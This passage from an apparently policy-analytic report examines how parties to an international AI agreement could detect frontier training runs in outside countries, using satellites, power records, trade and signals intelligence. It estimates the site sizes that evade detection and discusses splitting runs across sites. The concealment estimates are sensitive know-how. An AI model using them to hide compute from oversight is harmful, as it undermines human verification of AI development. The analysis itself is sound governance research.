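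The AI equivalent would be a small test data centre with no secrets in it. American and Chinese engineers could each install their meters and taps there while the other team tried to hide a training run. The experiment would need perhaps a few hundred chips, and the two governments could agree to it without first deciding what to limit. Shih and colleagues also want research on verification that both countries trust.

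## Observing training runs in countries outside an agreement

A country outside the agreement has no obligation to make declarations, install meters or admit inspectors. The parties can still use satellites, spies and trade records. They may also have authority over the lab doing the training or the company that owns the chips, and this authority often matters more than satellite imagery.

### Whose lab and whose chips

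A training run in a country outside the agreement is easiest to follow when the lab is from a member state, because that state can demand the lab's logs and bills wherever the servers are. Labs can have commercial reasons to train abroad. In 2024 the Institute for Progress described American AI firms looking abroad because they could not get enough power at home. But if the agreement covers only data centres on members' territory, such a run breaks no rule, so the limit should apply to labs as well as data centres.

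The host country is the main difficulty. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats location, ownership, workloads and the host country's circumstances as risks that ordinary commercial decisions do not account for. A host that has not signed the agreement could seize the chips in a crisis, or turn inspectors away even if the lab wanted to admit them.

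A lab from an outside country might instead rent chips from a cloud company based in a country that has joined the agreement. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. The cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has linked together and for how long, but it normally doesn't look at what the chips compute. The customer may also be a front company or may divide the work between several providers.

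Chinese companies can still lawfully rent advanced American chips through cloud services. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such "know your customer" rules, the US government cannot know how China is using compute.

The hardest case is a country that trains on its own chips in its own buildings, because no company in a country that has joined the agreement has records of the work. China would be in this position if it stayed outside an agreement and trained on Huawei's chips. The parties to the agreement would then have to rely mainly on national technical means.

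### What the parties can see without consent

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A data centre, its rough size and whether its cooling is running | Often a year or more before a new site opens | The chips, their user, or training as opposed to inference |
| Power supply | A large, steady load | From the building of the substation onwards | Whether the load is AI |
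| Chip and equipment purchases | How much compute the country could have | Usually months before use | Where the chips went after delivery |
| Movements of specialists | A new team, or one that has gone quiet | Perhaps before any building starts | What the team is working on |
| Signals intelligence | Plans, orders and names | At any stage, with luck | Proof that an agency can publish without losing its source |
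| The released model | What it can do, and its size if the weights are public | After training | Its training compute, or models the lab never releases |

Data centres are easy to spot from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove. From that they estimate how much power its computers use, and then infer the number of chips.

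Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks one Chinese site using satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025 an image showed coloured smears on the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and Epoch concluded that the first building was running. By August 2026 the site had about 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, but the images would not show whether it had.

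The 20 months between land clearing and operation would give a foreign government plenty of warning, but other sites give much less. In 2024 xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into its first Colossus data centre in about four months.

Satellite images can also show that an announcement was false or premature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the builder had not finished laying the foundations. For Colossus, the federation reports estimates of 200 to 500 megawatts based on the cooling equipment, compared with a published figure of 300. It found that ordinary satellite photographs are much better for tracking construction than for following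 work at a finished site, and are poorly suited to finding sites whose locations are unknown.

Identifying the user is harder still. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes the power and chip types of a Google site in Nebraska in some detail, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Outsiders who cannot be sure which part of Google uses that site will have more trouble working out which of a Chinese cloud company's hundreds of customers is using one of its sites.

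Public tracking of AI data centers is improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. On 3 December 2026 Epoch put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The rest may be missing because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites rather than because it is hidden. But most of the sites Epoch covers are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits, and a secretive state would publish far less.

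Intelligence agencies have better satellite imagery than Epoch, but they can still miss things. Confronting a country with evidence can stop a project, but it also shows the country what gave it away. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test in India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, and India held off. In 1998 India prepared more carefully and tested five devices. The CIA learned of the first tests from India's announcement.

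### How much power a run needs

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. With efficient cooling, the total is about 1.4 kilowatts. The 29,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore use

29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 41 megawatts

This is less than a quarter of the power of Horinger's computers and about a seventh of the published figure for Colossus. Epoch estimates that a single building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses 147 megawatts. A run that crosses California's threshold could therefore occupy a small part of a large site without anyone outside noticing.

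The figure also depends on the chips. At Horinger's average of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the run would take 61 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, which would cut 41 megawatts to about 10 in three years.

Many ordinary businesses use this much power. A large aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run continuously. Power records can therefore narrow the search, but they rarely identify an AI site by themselves.

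An outside country is also unlikely to share its electricity records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists trying to steal them as an option. The parties to the agreement could also estimate a site's load from substations and power lines. Kimpson and colleagues propose telling training from inference by the pattern of power use over time, but this requires a meter at the site.

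### Purchases, people and messages

Customs records can reveal a project before its chips are running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for a sudden rise in chip imports to a region whose known data centres could not use all the chips. Banks could also report unusually large payments for AI hardware. The paper cites a case in the early 2010s in which one bank's report of a suspicious transaction exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

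Both methods work best when the seller or the bank is in a country that has joined the agreement. They are much less useful for chips that a country makes itself, though its purchases of chipmaking machines give a rough idea of how many it could produce. Smuggled chips also tend to disappear from the records at the border.

A secret project needs specialists, and outsiders may notice when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Today a group of well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and moved to the same city would attract similar attention. But leading labs already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a stop in publishing is weaker evidence than it was in 1942.

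Signals intelligence, which means intercepting messages or breaking into computer systems, is the best way to learn what a site is for. An intercepted order to start a training run would show that the site is used for training, which no photograph could show. But the intelligence agency that intercepted the order might be unable to share it with other parties, because the target would then change its codes. Smaller members of the agreement would have to trust the agency's account without seeing the message.

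A released model is the most public evidence of a training run, but it arrives last. Anyone can test what the model can do, and if the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can also count its parameters exactly. To calculate the training compute, they also need the number of training tokens, for which they usually have to trust the developer's report. Distillation makes it harder to infer compute from capabilities, because it can let a small run produce a surprisingly capable model. A country outside the agreement also has no obligation to release anything.

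### How large a project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. A site this size usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so that much cooling equipment on a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

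By this estimate, satellites should find a single site built for a 41-megawatt run, but probably not one built for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would use only 4 megawatts. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below, though the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this program.

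Deliberate concealment changes the estimate a good deal. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their rough upper limit is a million chips, the number they expect investigators would be unable to trace to owners. They stress that nobody has studied active concealment enough to be confident about these numbers.

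A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A training run of that size would seriously violate most proposed limits, though it would be small for the largest labs.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert up to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, but this assumes that China has agreed to a deal. A country that never signed would not have to declare its chips, so the parties could know much less about how many it has. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

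How soon the parties find a project matters as much as whether they find it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) sets a two-year target for finding a project, because completed covert computation loses value as technology improves. It calculates how many physical inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least part of a covert network in the United States.

Suppose intelligence agencies have a fixed chance of finding a project each month. At 5% a month, they would have a 71% chance of finding it within two years:

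1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

To have a 95% chance of finding the site within two years, the parties would need a chance of nearly 12% each month. Even two years is a long time to allow if the training run takes 100 days. The parties would need to find the site during construction, or accept that they might learn of the model only after it had been trained.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, with a separate group for those aimed at covert projects. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how well these would work together.

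### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also spread a run over several buildings, as Google did when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres. This is normal practice when fast cables connect the sites. Splitting a run makes satellite detection harder because each building can be smaller. If five buildings shared the 41-megawatt run equally, each would use about 8 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

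The draft treaty would limit connections between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits a second. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the drafters chose this limit because it is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. MIRI has since begun to examine whether the limit is tight enough.

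Sending a one-terabyte update takes about five minutes at 25 gigabits a second. That is far too slow for a training method that exchanges updates every few seconds, but tolerable for one that does so every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1 did. The same update would take more than two hours on a home connection of one gigabit a second. Developers can also compress updates, though this may make training less efficient.

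INTELLECT-1 was a small model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 1,600 times as large. INTELLECT-1 shows that the method works, but it is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model in secret this way.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers an extreme case in which an evader uses groups of only 16 chips, each drawing power from a larger business. The evader would need about 130 such businesses to complete 10^26 FLOP in two years. Satellites would be nearly useless for finding the chips, but each business adds people who might reveal the operation.

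A large number of sites also makes random inspection more effective. If the 130 sites were hidden among 10,000 businesses that used enough power to conceal one, inspectors who visited 228 businesses at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site, by the IAEA's sampling formula. Inspectors can do this in a party state if they can recognise the chips. They cannot visit businesses in an outside country, so the parties would have to depend on informants and intercepted messages. Network traffic might help reveal the sites, since 130 seemingly ordinary businesses would be exchanging unusually large amounts of data.

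### Why most alarms would be false

Even good analysts would raise many false alarms, because most foreign data centres are not doing training that the agreement forbids its members to do. Suppose the parties watch 200 large sites abroad, and two are doing such training. If analysts flag 80% of the sites doing it and 5% of the others, they can expect about ten false alarms and one or two correct flags.

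Real breaches flagged: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

Innocent sites flagged: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

On average they flag 11.5 sites, of which only 1.6, or 14%, are breaking the rule. A government that acted on every flag would accuse about six sites that are complying with the rule for each one that is breaking it.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 20 of the 200 sites broke the rule, it would be 64%. The analysts cannot know in advance how many sites broke the rule, so two governments with the same photographs could reasonably reach different conclusions about a flagged site.

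A second source of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the parties check each flagged site with signals intelligence that has the same error rates. On average, 1.28 of the guilty sites and about 0.5 of the innocent ones would fail both checks, so 72% of the remaining suspicions would be correct. But the parties would catch 64% of breaches instead of 80%.

Satellite images and power estimates are not fully independent evidence. A cryptocurrency mine produces heat and uses steady power, as a data centre does, so analysts could mistake it for one even if they used both methods. An informant or an intercepted message is more likely to show what the site is for.

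Governments can also misread purchases. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets. The US government used the tubes in its public case for the 2003 invasion. The same AI chips can be used for frontier training or for other work, so buying them is even weaker evidence of what the buyer intends.

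The sensible response to most warning signs is therefore to look more closely or to ask the country privately for an explanation. A country outside the agreement doesn't have to answer, but it might if it would otherwise lose its supply of chips.

### Conditions on chips and cloud services

The parties' strongest means of influence is their control of most of the world's advanced chips. They could sell chips only to buyers who disclose the chips' locations and report large training runs, and suspend deliveries to any buyer who refuses.

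The United States tried something similar in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a framework that capped exports of AI chips to most countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity at home. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the framework used "verified end user" status to make emerging AI hubs adopt American standards and required cloud companies to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025 before its main requirements took effect, so it provides little evidence about whether such conditions work.

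China has reasons to want foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

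But selling chips to gain influence also gives the buyer compute. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If China later broke the conditions, the seller could stop future deliveries but could not easily recover the chips already delivered.

Renting out computing power gives the parties more control, because a cloud company can see the size of each job and cut off a customer within minutes. Shah and Feldman argue in Lawfare that the United States should support secure data centre hubs abroad to offer allies an alternative to Chinese providers and preserve American influence. An outside country might accept a hub to get computing power without building its own chip industry, although it would worry about depending on a service that a foreign government could switch off.

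### Reasons to join

Threats alone would encourage outside countries to develop their own supply, so an agreement also needs to benefit its members. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China bring in other countries as observers with almost no voting power. In return, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), these countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth AI creates.

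A country with few chips might find this offer attractive, since it would give up little that it could have achieved alone. China or another country with serious AI ambitions would want real influence over the rules. Astral Codex Ten treats the offer as a "nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. That may underestimate other countries, because the agreement is supposed to last until 2040 and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

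The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement and later gave poorer members money to replace the chemicals. Every country eventually joined. But industry soon had affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model.

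Nuclear trade is a less encouraging example. Since 1992, the main suppliers have generally sold reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008 they made an exception for India, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it. A country valuable enough as a customer or an ally may get the benefits without accepting all the conditions.

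### Whether runs outside defeat an agreement

Critics argue that an agreement is useless if countries outside it can train models undetected. The parties would slow down, an outside country would catch up, and the most dangerous models would belong to a government not bound by the agreement. Parties that suspected this would have good reason to leave, even though many such suspicions would be false.

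Supporters reply that only runs near the frontier matter, and that those are the hardest to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, now the largest, has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, based on the comparison with Horinger. In 100 days it could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times as much as a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could in the same time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Stargate Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers and as much electricity as the population of Seattle.

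Few countries could attempt a run this large. *America First* argues that only the United States can now produce a frontier model, so the country could slow down alone without China overtaking it. Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese companies have less compute than their American competitors but have responded by finding more efficient methods.

China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei's output of computing power would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, Epoch expects it to reach only about 11%.

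The supporters' reply is convincing while the frontier keeps advancing. It is weaker if the agreement stops frontier training, because an outside country then has a fixed target that becomes easier to reach every year. If each year performance per watt improves 1.6-fold and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, the power needed falls almost fivefold a year. A run that uses a million H100s and 1,400 megawatts today would need about 290 megawatts after one year, 60 after two and 13 after three. At 13 megawatts, it would be close to the size at which satellites start to miss even sites that nobody is hiding.

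A halt would probably slow this decline, since the frontier labs discover many of the better methods, but the decline would continue unless outside researchers stopped too. The parties therefore need a margin between the largest run they might miss and the smallest run they consider dangerous.

Suppose training runs become dangerous at 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and a site with 100,000 H100s could escape detection. Without better algorithms, the site would take about eight years to reach that level. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds a year, the site's owner could wait two years for better methods, start the run, and finish less than three years from today.

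The parties also have to decide what their own limit is for. If they want their monitored models to stay ahead of anything an outsider could train in secret, for defense, a limit of 10^26 FLOP is too low, because the hidden site could match it in 29 days. If they think any model above that level is too dangerous to build, raising the limit defeats its purpose, and they would do better to get better at detecting smaller sites. If the largest site that could stay hidden had 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, the three years would become about five.
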